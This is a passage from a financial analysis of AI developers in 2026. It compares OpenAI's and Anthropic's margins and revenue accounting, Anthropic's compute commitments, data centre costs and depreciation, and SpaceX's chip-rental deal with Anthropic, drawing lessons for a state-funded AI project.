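In one year, revenue grew 3.5-fold and costs grew slightly less than threefold. The loss per dollar of sales therefore fell by a third, but the total loss more than doubled.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2026. Dina reports that OpenAI's adjusted margin improved from −150% to −109% between the second and third quarters. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion but costs rose by $4.1 billion, so the company needed $0.8 billion more from outside. The margin improves whenever sales grow by a larger percentage than the loss does. That may encourage an investor, but the size of the deficit matters more to a legislature deciding how much to grant a project.

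Comparing the 2026 margins with the 2025 accounts overstates the improvement. The audited 2025 loss of $1.60 per dollar of revenue includes stock pay, but the $1.09 loss for the third quarter of 2026 does not. Including the $2.6 billion of stock pay, the third-quarter loss was about $1.35 per dollar of revenue.

As 金融界 cautions, neither figure is the amount of cash OpenAI used, for the same reasons that Anthropic's operating loss differs from its cash flow.

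### Comparing the two companies' revenue

Anthropic reported $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter and OpenAI reported $10.0 billion, but they counted sales through partners differently. Dina explains that Anthropic includes the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

If a third of Anthropic's sales went through cloud partners and the partners kept 20% of the price, counting only Anthropic's share would have reduced its third-quarter revenue by $1.1 billion, to $15.8 billion. Its revenue would have fallen to OpenAI's level only if the partners had kept 41% of the revenue from all its customers, including those who bought directly. The counting method therefore exaggerates Anthropic's lead but cannot account for it.

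The method doesn't affect operating profit, but it changes every ratio that includes revenue. In the example, compute would rise from 58% to 62% of revenue, although the company had bought the same amount of compute. Anyone using Anthropic's ratios to plan a state project would first need to know whether the project would sell through cloud companies and how much of the revenue they would keep.

### Why OpenAI loses so much more

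In the third quarter, OpenAI's operating result, with stock pay counted as a cost, was about $13 billion worse than Anthropic's. Lower revenue accounted for $7 billion of the difference and higher costs for $6 billion. OpenAI would still have lost about $6.5 billion in the quarter if it had matched Anthropic's revenue but kept its own costs, and $7.5 billion if it had matched Anthropic's costs but kept its own revenue.

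One common explanation is that Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, writes that Anthropic cornered the corporate market with its coding tools while OpenAI lagged with a more consumer-focused model. Businesses that use agents all day can spend heavily. About 250 Anthropic customers each spent at least $10 million over twelve months. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, and consumers bring in about half its revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), or roughly $17 a month for each paying user. At that rate, OpenAI needs about 50,000 subscribers to bring in $10 million a year.

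OpenAI is now moving in the same direction. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that its business sales doubled in the third quarter and now make up more than half of revenue. If so, they rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion and accounted for about three-quarters of the company's growth. But its operating loss also increased. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery partly to "aggressive price cuts", so some of the new sales may have earned very little. One quarter is weak evidence, but it suggests that finding business customers is not enough by itself to cover running costs.

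Free users are another likely reason, since OpenAI has only recently begun to earn anything from them. It started showing advertisements in February 2026 and said in August that they were on course to bring in $1 billion a year, according to Landymore. That is about 2% of the roughly $50 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI reported for the end of September.

Free users cost OpenAI at most roughly $9.5 billion in 2025, less than half of its operating loss that year. This limit, based on the company's 2025 accounts, counts half the cost of revenue and the whole marketing budget. The GPT-5 study put free users' share of the inference bill at 40% to 50%, and OpenAI seems to record some of their cost as marketing. The true figure must be lower, since OpenAI also has salespeople and buys ordinary advertising. Dropping all free users would also have lost OpenAI revenue, because some of them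 become paying users.

Research accounts for the largest part of the loss. In 2025 OpenAI spent about $6 billion more on research than its entire revenue. Even if serving customers and marketing had cost nothing, it would have lost $7.7 billion. Zitron reports that $10.59 billion of the research spending went to Microsoft, and believes most of this was for training models.

This does not necessarily mean that Anthropic runs a better kind of business. In the first half of 2025 it had an operating loss of $2.1 billion on revenue of about $1.2 billion, a worse ratio of loss to revenue than OpenAI's for that year. Over the following twelve months its costs grew about fivefold and its revenue fourteenfold. Anthropic reached break-even because its sales grew faster than almost any other company's ever have, even as it bought far more compute.

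A state project with Anthropic's customer base and budget could therefore still lose money, as OpenAI does, if its sales grew at an ordinary rate. The government could choose to spend less on research than OpenAI does, but it cannot control how quickly businesses buy its models.

### How secure Anthropic's position is

Many of the critics accept Anthropic's figures but doubt that they will last. Kedrosky notes that more than 80% of the company's third-quarter revenue came from models released within the previous six months. In his view, Anthropic has to keep renewing its product and earning back its costs before customers leave. He expects that as rival models become more alike, the company will be much less able to charge a premium for its newest ones.

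The 80% figure can mean less than it seems to. When a developer releases a better model every few months, most of its customers will switch to each new one, but they might have kept paying for the old one if nothing better had come out. The figure still suggests that research is a permanent running cost in this market.

Mowshowitz is more optimistic and thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter. Both published before the 2 November amendment, so neither had the full third-quarter results. The full results support Mowshowitz on revenue, which was still growing fast, and Kedrosky on prices.

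Anthropic's growth has also come largely from existing customers spending more. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much as a group. Over the same period, the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year has risen from 950 to more than 11,900, so Anthropic has been gaining new customers too. About 1,900 of them spend more than $1 million. The 250 that spend at least $10 million together account for at least $2.5 billion, and probably a good deal more.

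Most of these customers can leave or cut back quickly. Kahn reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, less than it sold in the second quarter alone. The company has been trying to sign customers to multi-year contracts with a minimum spend in exchange for lower prices per token, which makes revenue safer but smaller.

With margins this thin, a small drop in sales would have a large effect. If Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had been 5% lower and its costs the same, its operating loss would have been $1.4 billion instead of $0.6 billion. A private company with more than $100 billion in the bank can survive many such quarters, but a state project without reserves would have to ask the legislature for money after the first. Even a state project that broke even on average would therefore need a large cash reserve or a standing right to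 borrow.

Anthropic depends partly on suppliers that are also its competitors. It rents much of its compute from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also sell its models. Kedrosky compares this with Microsoft's past treatment of competitors that relied on Windows to reach their customers. Tsai (2026) quotes a similar worry from The Register in *Anthropic S-1*, a collection of press comment on the prospectus. A government might have more bargaining power over these companies than Anthropic has, but it would also be competing with them.

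Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research quoted by MarketWatch, thinks Anthropic has used its capital efficiently so far, but that the coming quarters will test this as the company takes direct control of more of its computing. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute, and very little of that is included in its running costs yet.

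## Paying for chips and data centres

Anthropic's contracts barely affect its current results because a company that rents computers records the cost as it uses them. A company that buys computers deducts their price from its profits gradually, as with Alder's chips. A reported profit can therefore leave out most of what a project has paid or promised to pay.

### How rented and owned compute appear in the accounts

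| | When the developer pays | Cost in this year's profit | Where the rest appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term rental | As it uses the capacity | The year's rent | Nowhere |
| Long-term rental contract | As the supplier delivers, often with a minimum | The year's rent | In a note on purchase commitments |
| Lease of particular chips | In instalments | A year's share of the lease | As a debt, once the lease begins |
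| Purchase | Before or on delivery | A year's share of the price (depreciation) | As an asset that loses value each year |

Alder, the invented firm, paid $60 million for chips in December and had a free cash flow of −$50 million. If it had leased the same chips for five years, its free cash flow would have been about +$10 million. Epoch AI notes that a finance lease, which is in effect a purchase by instalments, takes little cash at signing. Alder would have paid more for the chips in the end, since the leasing company needs a profit.

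Large companies use leases in this way too. Meta is providing only 20% of the $41 billion that two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas are expected to cost, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Other investors are supplying the remaining $33 billion or so, which Meta will repay by renting the buildings from 2028 and 2029.

### What a gigawatt costs

Builders measure large AI data centres by the electrical power they can draw. One gigawatt would power around a million US homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the typical cost of a gigawatt of servers at $44 billion. Chips and other computing hardware accounted for $30 billion of that, and the remaining $14 billion covered costs such as land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment.

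More recent estimates are slightly higher. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2026 that a one-gigawatt site would cost about $50 billion (EconoTimes, *Huang Says Telecom Infrastructure Could Support Distributed AI Networks*, 2026). Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* puts the cost of a site with Nvidia's newest chips at up to $47 billion. About $32 billion of that would buy 3,557 racks of servers at $9.1 million each.

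"A gigawatt" in an announcement may refer to the power for the servers alone or for the whole site. Cooling and other equipment also need power, so a site typically draws about 1.3 times as much as its servers. A site with a total supply of one gigawatt can therefore run only about three-quarters of a gigawatt of servers.

To turn the price into a yearly charge, Epoch AI multiplies it by a capital recovery factor. This is the fixed yearly payment, as a share of the price, that repays the price and gives investors a return by the time the asset wears out. For an asset that lasts *n* years and money that costs *r* a year, the factor is

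*r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

With *r* at 8% and *n* at five years, the factor is 0.25, so $10 billion of chips would cost $2.5 billion a year, compared with $2 billion if *r* were zero. Epoch AI uses factors of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. The table applies Epoch AI's factors to Huang's $50 billion, split in the same proportions as the 2025 estimate.

| One gigawatt | Price | Yearly charge |
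|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing hardware | $34bn | × 0.24 = $8.2bn |
| Land, buildings, cooling, electrical equipment | $16bn | × 0.13 = $2.1bn |
| Electricity | – | $0.6bn |
| Total | $50bn | $10.9bn |

The electricity figure uses Epoch AI's assumptions that servers run at 71% of capacity on average and that power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. An analyst quoted in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* gives $1.3 billion, but this assumes a price of 15 cents and, by implication, a site running at full capacity. Even $1.3 billion is a small part of the total. Epoch AI estimates that a complete site costs about $8.5 billion a year, including staff, maintenance and taxes, but it assumes an older generation of Nvidia chips. A range of $8.5 billion to $11 billion a year therefore seems reasonable for an owner.

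Renting can cost about the same or several times as much, depending on the length of the contract. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, used builders' disclosures to estimate that a gigawatt rents for about $40 billion a year on contracts of three to six months. Contracts of five years or more cost between a quarter and just under half of that, or roughly $10 billion to $20 billion a year. If Anthropic paid prices like these, the short-term compute it bought for $5.0 billion in the third quarter would have cost at most $2.5 billion under five-year contracts, a saving of several times its operating loss.

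### Why a project can break even and still need cash

Suppose a project doubles its spending on chips every year and reaches $10 billion this year. It writes off each purchase evenly over five years, starting in the year it buys the chips.

| Chips bought | Price | Charge in this year's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Four years ago | $0.625bn | $0.125bn |
| Three years ago | $1.25bn | $0.25bn |
| Two years ago | $2.5bn | $0.5bn |
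| Last year | $5bn | $1bn |
| This year | $10bn | $2bn |
| Total charge | | $3.875bn |

The charge is about 39% of this year's spending. In general terms, it is

(1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + 1⁄16) ÷ 5 = 0.3875

If the project's sales exactly cover its costs, including this charge, it reports break-even. But it has only $3.9 billion to put towards $10 billion of chips, so someone else has to supply the other $6.1 billion. If spending doubles again next year, the gap will be $12.3 billion, though the project can still report break-even.

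If spending stops growing, the gap closes as the charge catches up. With purchases constant at $10 billion a year, the charge rises to $5.75 billion the next year, then to $7.5 billion, $9 billion and finally $10 billion. The project would then have to earn $6.1 billion a year more than it does now to keep breaking even, despite spending no more on purchases. This complicates Amodei's argument that profits will appear once development costs level off, because part of the cost of the growth years reaches the accounts only after growth has ended.

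Slower growth makes the effect smaller. If spending rises by 70% a year, the accounts include about 45% of the latest year's purchases.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Most of Anthropic's commitments are for computing capacity that suppliers have not yet delivered. The amended prospectus of 2 November 2026 put the total at $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months of the end of September. A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion and the twelve-month figure to $70.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It also put the amount due before the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion, which is enough to work out a rough payment schedule.

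| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 – September 2027 | $70.7bn | $71bn |
| October 2027 – December 2030 | $380.9bn | $117bn |
| 2031 – 2045 | $449.3bn | $30bn |

The second period is harder to pay for. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026. To pay $117 billion a year at that ratio, it would need annual sales of about $200 billion, three times its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. If sales stayed at the third-quarter rate, these contracts alone would cost $49 billion a year more than the company took in. Mowshowitz also expects Anthropic to need more compute than it has signed for.

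Anthropic could not easily avoid paying much of this. Whether or not it uses the capacity, it owes at least $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033 (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can cancel parts of the Microsoft contract only for capacity that Microsoft has failed to deliver. These three minimums come to $276.2 billion, or 31% of the November total. The firm amount is certainly larger, because other suppliers' contracts also contain minimums, but it is probably below $690 billion, because $213.8 billion is conditional or can be terminated by Anthropic.

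Anthropic's contracted future sales stood at $10.8 billion in June, about 15% of the compute payments due in the following year. Kahn says this mismatch could badly squeeze the company if business conditions change, and Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that revenue has to grow rapidly to meet its compute commitments.

A developer has to reserve capacity 12 to 18 months before it is available, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026), so it can't avoid the mismatch by waiting for orders. Amodei said in December 2025 that reserving too little sends customers to competitors, while reserving too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. He said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecast. That is cautious if the forecast is sound, but nobody has much experience forecasting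 sales that grow this fast.

Anthropic can make the payments due in the coming year. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion under existing credit lines. Together, these are about twice the amount due.

### What the large technology companies are spending

The companies that own most of the data centres have a similar problem, although they earn large profits from other businesses. The spending plans below are from Fitzgerald, and the cash flows from 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

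| | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220bn | −$33.5bn |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205bn | −$9.1bn |
| Microsoft | $170bn | +$18.6bn |
| Meta | $135–145bn | −$2.1bn |

*Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that big tech companies, including Oracle, spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $542.9 billion from operations. Their capital spending had not exceeded their operating cash flow in any earlier year in the data, which go back to 2011. A year before, operating cash flow exceeded capital spending by $143.5 billion.

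One quarter can exaggerate the trend. A $5.2 billion European fine and a growing stock of its own chips for sale both reduced Alphabet's cash flow. But Epoch AI found that the five companies' capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by only 23%, so a shortfall was coming even without the fine and the chip stock. The rating agency S&P expects six large technology companies to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only around 2029.

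The companies aren't necessarily losing money on AI. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on revenue of $46 billion in the third quarter, while Amazon as a whole was paying out far more cash than it took in. This is the doubling example at a very large scale. A new state project would probably be in a weaker position, without an online shop or advertising business to pay for the early purchases.

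### Who supplies the missing money

Investors supply most of the money for chips and data centres by buying shares and bonds. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had raised $255.34 billion in 2026 by early June, more than twice the 2025 total, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). The Decoder reports that Alphabet alone raised $85 billion by selling shares. In October Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first in US dollars since 2017, even though cash from its operations still paid for what it was building. The five companies have also cut spending on share buybacks by 83%.

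Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 was the largest ever. The company sold 956.4 million of the 980 million shares on offer at $83 each, raising about $79.4 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders sold the rest, bringing the total to $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic raised more from the listing than the $70.7 billion it owes for compute and other purchases over a year. Added to its September reserves, the money would pay for its commitments until roughly the end of 2028, even if its sales only just covered its other costs.

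Anthropic is starting to rely on lenders as well as shareholders, and lenders, unlike shareholders, can demand their money back. It plans to take more direct control of its computing by leasing chips for $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Its suppliers would provide some of the financing, with up to $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

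Broadcom's loan would pay Anthropic's chip rent. It carries 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once and repaid it after five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Such a loan helps a developer that has little cash now and expects much more later, but the developer's cash flow looks best in the years when its debt is growing fastest.

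Augment Pulse reported in June 2026 that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were raising about $36 billion for a separate company that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, puts the debt at about $35 billion and notes that Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. Anthropic gets the chips without paying for them upfront, but Broadcom and the lenders lose money if Anthropic stops paying and the chips turn out to be worth little.

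All of this depends on investors being willing to keep funding it. Meta's shares fell 7% after it reported good sales and higher spending, and a week later Alphabet's fell by more than 12% in one day (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Both companies could still raise money, but issuing new shares is a more expensive way to do it when the share price falls.

### What a state could use instead

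A state project can sell shares only if the government is willing to share ownership. The government could also borrow by selling bonds and pass the money on. Most governments of rich countries can borrow more cheaply than a private developer, but this saves a smaller share of the yearly cost of chips than of buildings, because most of a chip's yearly cost comes from its short life. Suppose a government pays 4% and a developer pays 9%, the rate on Broadcom's loan. For $10 billion of chips that last five years, the yearly charge would be $2.25 billion for the government and $2.57 billion for the developer, a saving of about an eighth. For $10 billion of buildings that last twenty years, the charge would be $0.74 billion instead of $1.10 billion, a saving of a third.

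A one-off grant would avoid interest, and the doubling example shows roughly how large it would have to be. If the project reported break-even every year, its past purchases would have used $12.25 billion of outside money by the end of this year. If spending then stayed at $10 billion a year, the project would need another $7.75 billion over the next three years. After that, the yearly charge would equal the cost of replacements, so the project would need no more outside money for chips. The grant would therefore have to cover $20 billion, or two years of chip spending at the final level, plus the cost of buildings and any losses before break-even. A project that kept doubling its spending would use up any fixed grant, so a legislature that wanted to give money only once would have to decide the project's final size in advance.

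Third, the project could borrow in its own name with a state guarantee, much as Broadcom guarantees the debt on Anthropic's leased chips. The expected cost of the guarantee depends partly on how much the chips could be sold for if the project failed. If the chance of default were one in ten, guaranteeing $29 billion of debt would have an expected cost of $1.45 billion if the chips were worth half the debt, or $2.9 billion if they were worth nothing.

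### How long chips keep their value

Alphabet says its servers generally have useful lives of six years and its data centres seven to forty years. Nvidia makes a stronger case for durability. *NVIDIA Pushes the AI Factory From Rack to Asset Class* (Vincent, 2026) describes the $500 billion capital initiative Nvidia has announced and its argument that compute is a form of infrastructure. Nvidia's view should be treated with some caution, because it sells the chips and its customers can borrow more against an asset that lasts longer.

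Sceptics think that companies are writing off their chips too slowly. Dubach, in *AI Capex Arms Race*, argues that the cost of inference is falling by a factor of 50 to 200 a year, and that existing chips may stop being useful before their owners finish paying for them. I think Dubach reads too much into the falling cost, since part of the fall comes from better models and software, which also run on old chips.

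 Only the part that comes from better hardware makes old chips less useful.

An old chip is worth running as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost. Electricity for a gigawatt of chips costs at most about $1.3 billion a year, while even the cheaper five-year contracts bring in about $10 billion a year. Rents could therefore fall by more than four-fifths before an owner had reason to switch the chips off.

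An owner who can't get more power may replace chips that still work, to free up electricity for better ones. Suppose new chips do three times as much work with the same electricity and cost $8.2 billion a year for a gigawatt. If the old chips still earn $5 billion a year, replacing them brings in another $10 billion a year, which is more than the new chips cost. High demand can therefore shorten a chip's life at the best sites, though the owner might still sell the old chips to someone with power to spare.

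Customers who sign five-year contracts presumably expect the chips to be useful for that long. But they pay less than half the short-term price, which may partly reflect an expectation that rents will fall. Lenders to the company that leases Google's chips to Anthropic have a guarantee on more than four-fifths of the debt, apparently because they were unwilling to rely on the chips and Anthropic's rent alone.

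Five years is a defensible planning assumption for the life of the chips, but a project should also check whether it could survive if they lasted only three. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt would cost about $13 billion a year if the computing hardware lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven, compared with its central figure of $8.5 billion. In the doubling example, writing the chips off over three years would raise this year's charge from $3.9 billion to $5.8 billion. A project that would have reported breaking even would then report a loss of almost $2 billion, with the same sales and cash spending.

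## Selling computing power instead of model access

A project that owns its chips can rent them to other developers, who use them to run their own models. SpaceX, the rocket company that took over Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026, sells access to its model, Grok, and also rents chips to Anthropic, a competing AI developer.

### How renting differs from selling a model

A state project that had fallen behind the frontier could still find customers for its computing power, because renting it out doesn't require a good model. It could do so even if it had as much trouble selling enough model access as MiniMax and Z.ai have had.

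Sellers of computing power can also get much firmer commitments from customers than sellers of model access can. Most of Anthropic's customers can leave or cut back at short notice, but Anthropic has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft for a minimum amount of capacity whether or not it uses it.

Price is the weak point because a tenant can rent the same chip elsewhere. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the rent for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, at about $3 an hour in 2023 and in the low $2s during 2024. Prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), most likely because OpenAI and Anthropic were renting so much.

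The cost of owning and running chips barely changes when the rental price does. Suppose a chip costs its owner $1.80 an hour. If it rents for $3 an hour, the owner keeps $1.20, or 40% of the rent. If it rents for $2.20, the owner keeps 40 cents, or 18%, so a fall of about a quarter in the rent cuts the profit by two-thirds.

Long contracts protect against such falls, but they pay less. If a gigawatt rents for $10 billion to $20 billion a year on a five-year contract, a landlord with yearly costs of $10 billion would break even at the bottom of the range and keep half the rent at the top.

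EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner expects more than 80% of specialist companies that rent out computing power to lose their independence by 2030. Gartner estimates that data centre owners need $8.5 trillion by then but will see at most $3.6 trillion of AI-linked revenue. The estimate is uncertain, but it would have to be wrong by more than half for the average owner to do well.

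### SpaceX's contract with Anthropic

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June, confirms the terms reported in the press. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026, for about 325,000 Nvidia chips at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II. After the first three months, either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

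The companies have since changed those terms. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares SpaceX's filing with the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent at full delivery | $1.25bn | about $3.1bn, from December |
| Total if the agreements run their full term | $44–46bn | up to $120.5bn |
| End date | May 2029 | 2029 |
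| Earliest notice | after three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

The totals are much larger than the rent SpaceX can count on. Under the June terms, Anthropic could have left by early November 2026 after paying for six months, which comes to at most $7.5 billion, or about a sixth of the total. Under the October terms, it could leave one agreement in early April 2027 and the other at the end of May. From December, SpaceX can count on four to six months' rent, or $12 billion to $19 billion, depending on how the $3.1 billion monthly rent is split between the two agreements.

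Musk said in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. The short term lets SpaceX take the chips back for its own models. SpaceX also told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, that it could easily find other customers for the capacity because frontier compute was scarce.

That was probably true in June 2026, but it is weak protection. Anthropic is most likely to give notice when its sales disappoint or when it can rent more cheaply elsewhere. In either case, compute may no longer be scarce, and SpaceX would be looking for new tenants while rents were falling.

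### Whether the rent covers the cost of the chips

The first site, Colossus, has more than 220,000 of the chips and draws a little over 300 megawatts. If the other 105,000 or so are Nvidia's newer GB200s, which draw about 2.1 kilowatts each including supporting equipment, the June contract covered roughly half a gigawatt. At $50 billion a gigawatt, that capacity would cost about $26 billion to build.

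The June rent came to $15 billion a year. If power and upkeep cost $1 billion a year, SpaceX would recover the $26 billion in just under two years. That is very fast for chips that may last five years, but the six months of guaranteed rent would have covered less than a third of the cost.

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts the payback period at under a month. It relies on an early draft of the filing, in which SpaceX said its first two Colossus II clusters cost $2.7 million a megawatt. That figure almost certainly excludes the chips. Morningstar calls it a fourfold improvement on the industry benchmark, which implies a benchmark of about $11 million a megawatt. A site without chips costs close to that, and a complete site costs about four times as much.

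The rent also looks high for such a large customer. Epoch AI counts a GB200 as about 2.5 H100s and Colossus as around 300,000 H100s. On that basis, Anthropic agreed to pay about $3 an hour per H100 equivalent, well above the price of an ordinary one-year rental in 2024. Epoch AI also suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. A state project that planned around this contract would be assuming that the 2026 shortage will last.

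The accounts of SpaceX's AI division show how quickly renting out computing power can change a developer's results. The division also includes Grok, the social network X and, since the third quarter, the coding company Cursor.

| SpaceX's AI division, $ billions | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Operating loss | 6.4 | 2.5 | 1.3 | – |
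| Capital spending | 12.7 | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 |

The figures for 2025 and the first quarter are from SpaceX. The second-quarter figures are from Fortune (2026), except for capital spending, which is from S&P Global (2026). The third-quarter figures are from EconoTimes.

SpaceX's AI division probably made its first profit in the third quarter. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports an operating profit of $2.79 billion for the whole company, of which satellite internet earned $2.37 billion. That leaves about $0.4 billion for AI and rockets together. The rocket business is paying to develop the new Starship and has probably been losing money, so AI may have earned more than $0.4 billion.

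Most of the new revenue seems to have come from one customer. It supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5.03 billion, and Bloomberg has identified it as Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The $5.03 billion is two-thirds of the AI division's revenue and nearly equals the $5.0 billion Anthropic spent on short-term compute that quarter. Anthropic gave this spending as the main reason for its operating loss, so much of SpaceX's gain appears to have come from payments that contributed to that loss.

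Even with this tenant, SpaceX's AI business earns far too little to pay for its own expansion. In the first nine months of 2026 it took in $10.9 billion and spent $39.9 billion on capital projects. Analysts cited by Gerut expect the company's debt to grow from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029.

The choice of profit measure matters even more for a company that rents out computing power than for one that sells model access. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in the second quarter the AI division had an operating loss of $1.26 billion (a margin of −49%) but an adjusted EBITDA of $1.15 billion (a margin of 45%). EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, so it leaves out the yearly charge for chips and buildings, which is the largest cost of renting out computing power. A state project that reported only EBITDA could look profitable for years while its chips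 wore out and it had no money to replace them.

### The conflict with the project's own models

While a chip is rented out, the project can't use it to train or run its own models. To cover the cost of all its chips, a project must rent out a share equal to the yearly cost of a gigawatt divided by the yearly rent for a gigawatt. The table assumes that a gigawatt costs $10 billion a year and that tenants rent all the capacity offered.

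| Yearly rent per gigawatt | Share to rent out | Share left for the project |
|---|---|---|
| $10bn (cheapest five-year contracts) | 100% | 0% |
| $15bn | 67% | 33% |
| $20bn (dearest five-year contracts) | 50% | 50% |
| $29bn (SpaceX's June terms) | 34% | 66% |

If a gigawatt rented for $15 billion a year, a project that wanted one gigawatt for itself would have to build three and rent out two. The three would cost about $150 billion to build, and the rent would leave nothing for research staff or other overheads. If those cost another $3 billion a year, the project would have to rent out 2.2 of its three gigawatts, leaving 0.8 for its own use.

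Firmer contracts make the conflict worse. SpaceX can take back its chips within a few months, but its income is uncertain as a result. A project with five-year contracts would have a steadier income, but if its researchers needed more compute in the second year for a promising method, it would have to wait or rent from another provider at the short-term price.

Selling model access usually earns more than renting out the same chips, if customers want the model. In 2025 OpenAI, which rents nearly all its compute, took in about $1.74 for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers. The owners of that compute would have received at most the dollar. Renting out chips therefore makes most sense when the project can't fill them with paying work of its own.

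Chips used for research earn nothing at the time, so they are the obvious ones to rent out when money is short. Renting them out could damage a project whose purpose is to build AGI. Each year it would do a little less research to meet its budget, and its models would probably fall further behind, leaving it more dependent on rental income.

SpaceX says it has enough capacity for both its tenants and its own models. The June contract took more than a third of the 1.4 gigawatts SpaceX had in mid-2026. The October rent is about two and a half times as high. At the June price per chip, that rent would pay for around 1.3 gigawatts, nearly all of SpaceX's mid-2026 capacity, though the price may have risen and SpaceX is still building quickly.

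SpaceX also had less compute than its main rivals before it started renting it out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute, measured in H100 equivalents, each of five leading developers was using for research, training and serving customers in December 2025.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
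| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

SpaceX rented out the whole of the first Colossus site, giving up the equivalent of about half the compute it had been using at the end of 2025. It is replacing this by expanding Colossus II to the equivalent of around 1.4 million H100s. A state project could do the same only if it could build as quickly or started with far more chips than it needed.

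### How large the rental market is

The five developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the world had the equivalent of 12 million to 16 million in operation, depending on how long new chips take to install, and that the five probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and other kinds of AI, such as image generators and the systems that choose posts and ads on social networks.

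Much of that remainder is not for rent, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and use a good deal of it in their older businesses. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use. Epoch AI reports that they spent about $23 billion on cloud compute in 2025. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion in 2026, and Anthropic spent $18.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of that year. Together they will spend nearly $80 billion in 2026 if Anthropic's fourth-quarter bill only matches its third.

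A state project could sell a spare gigawatt of computing power without flooding this market. With the mix of Nvidia chips in use in 2025, a gigawatt would power the equivalent of a little under a million H100s, or about 6% of the larger estimate of world supply. Epoch AI expects supply to roughly triple in 2026, which would reduce the share to about 2%.

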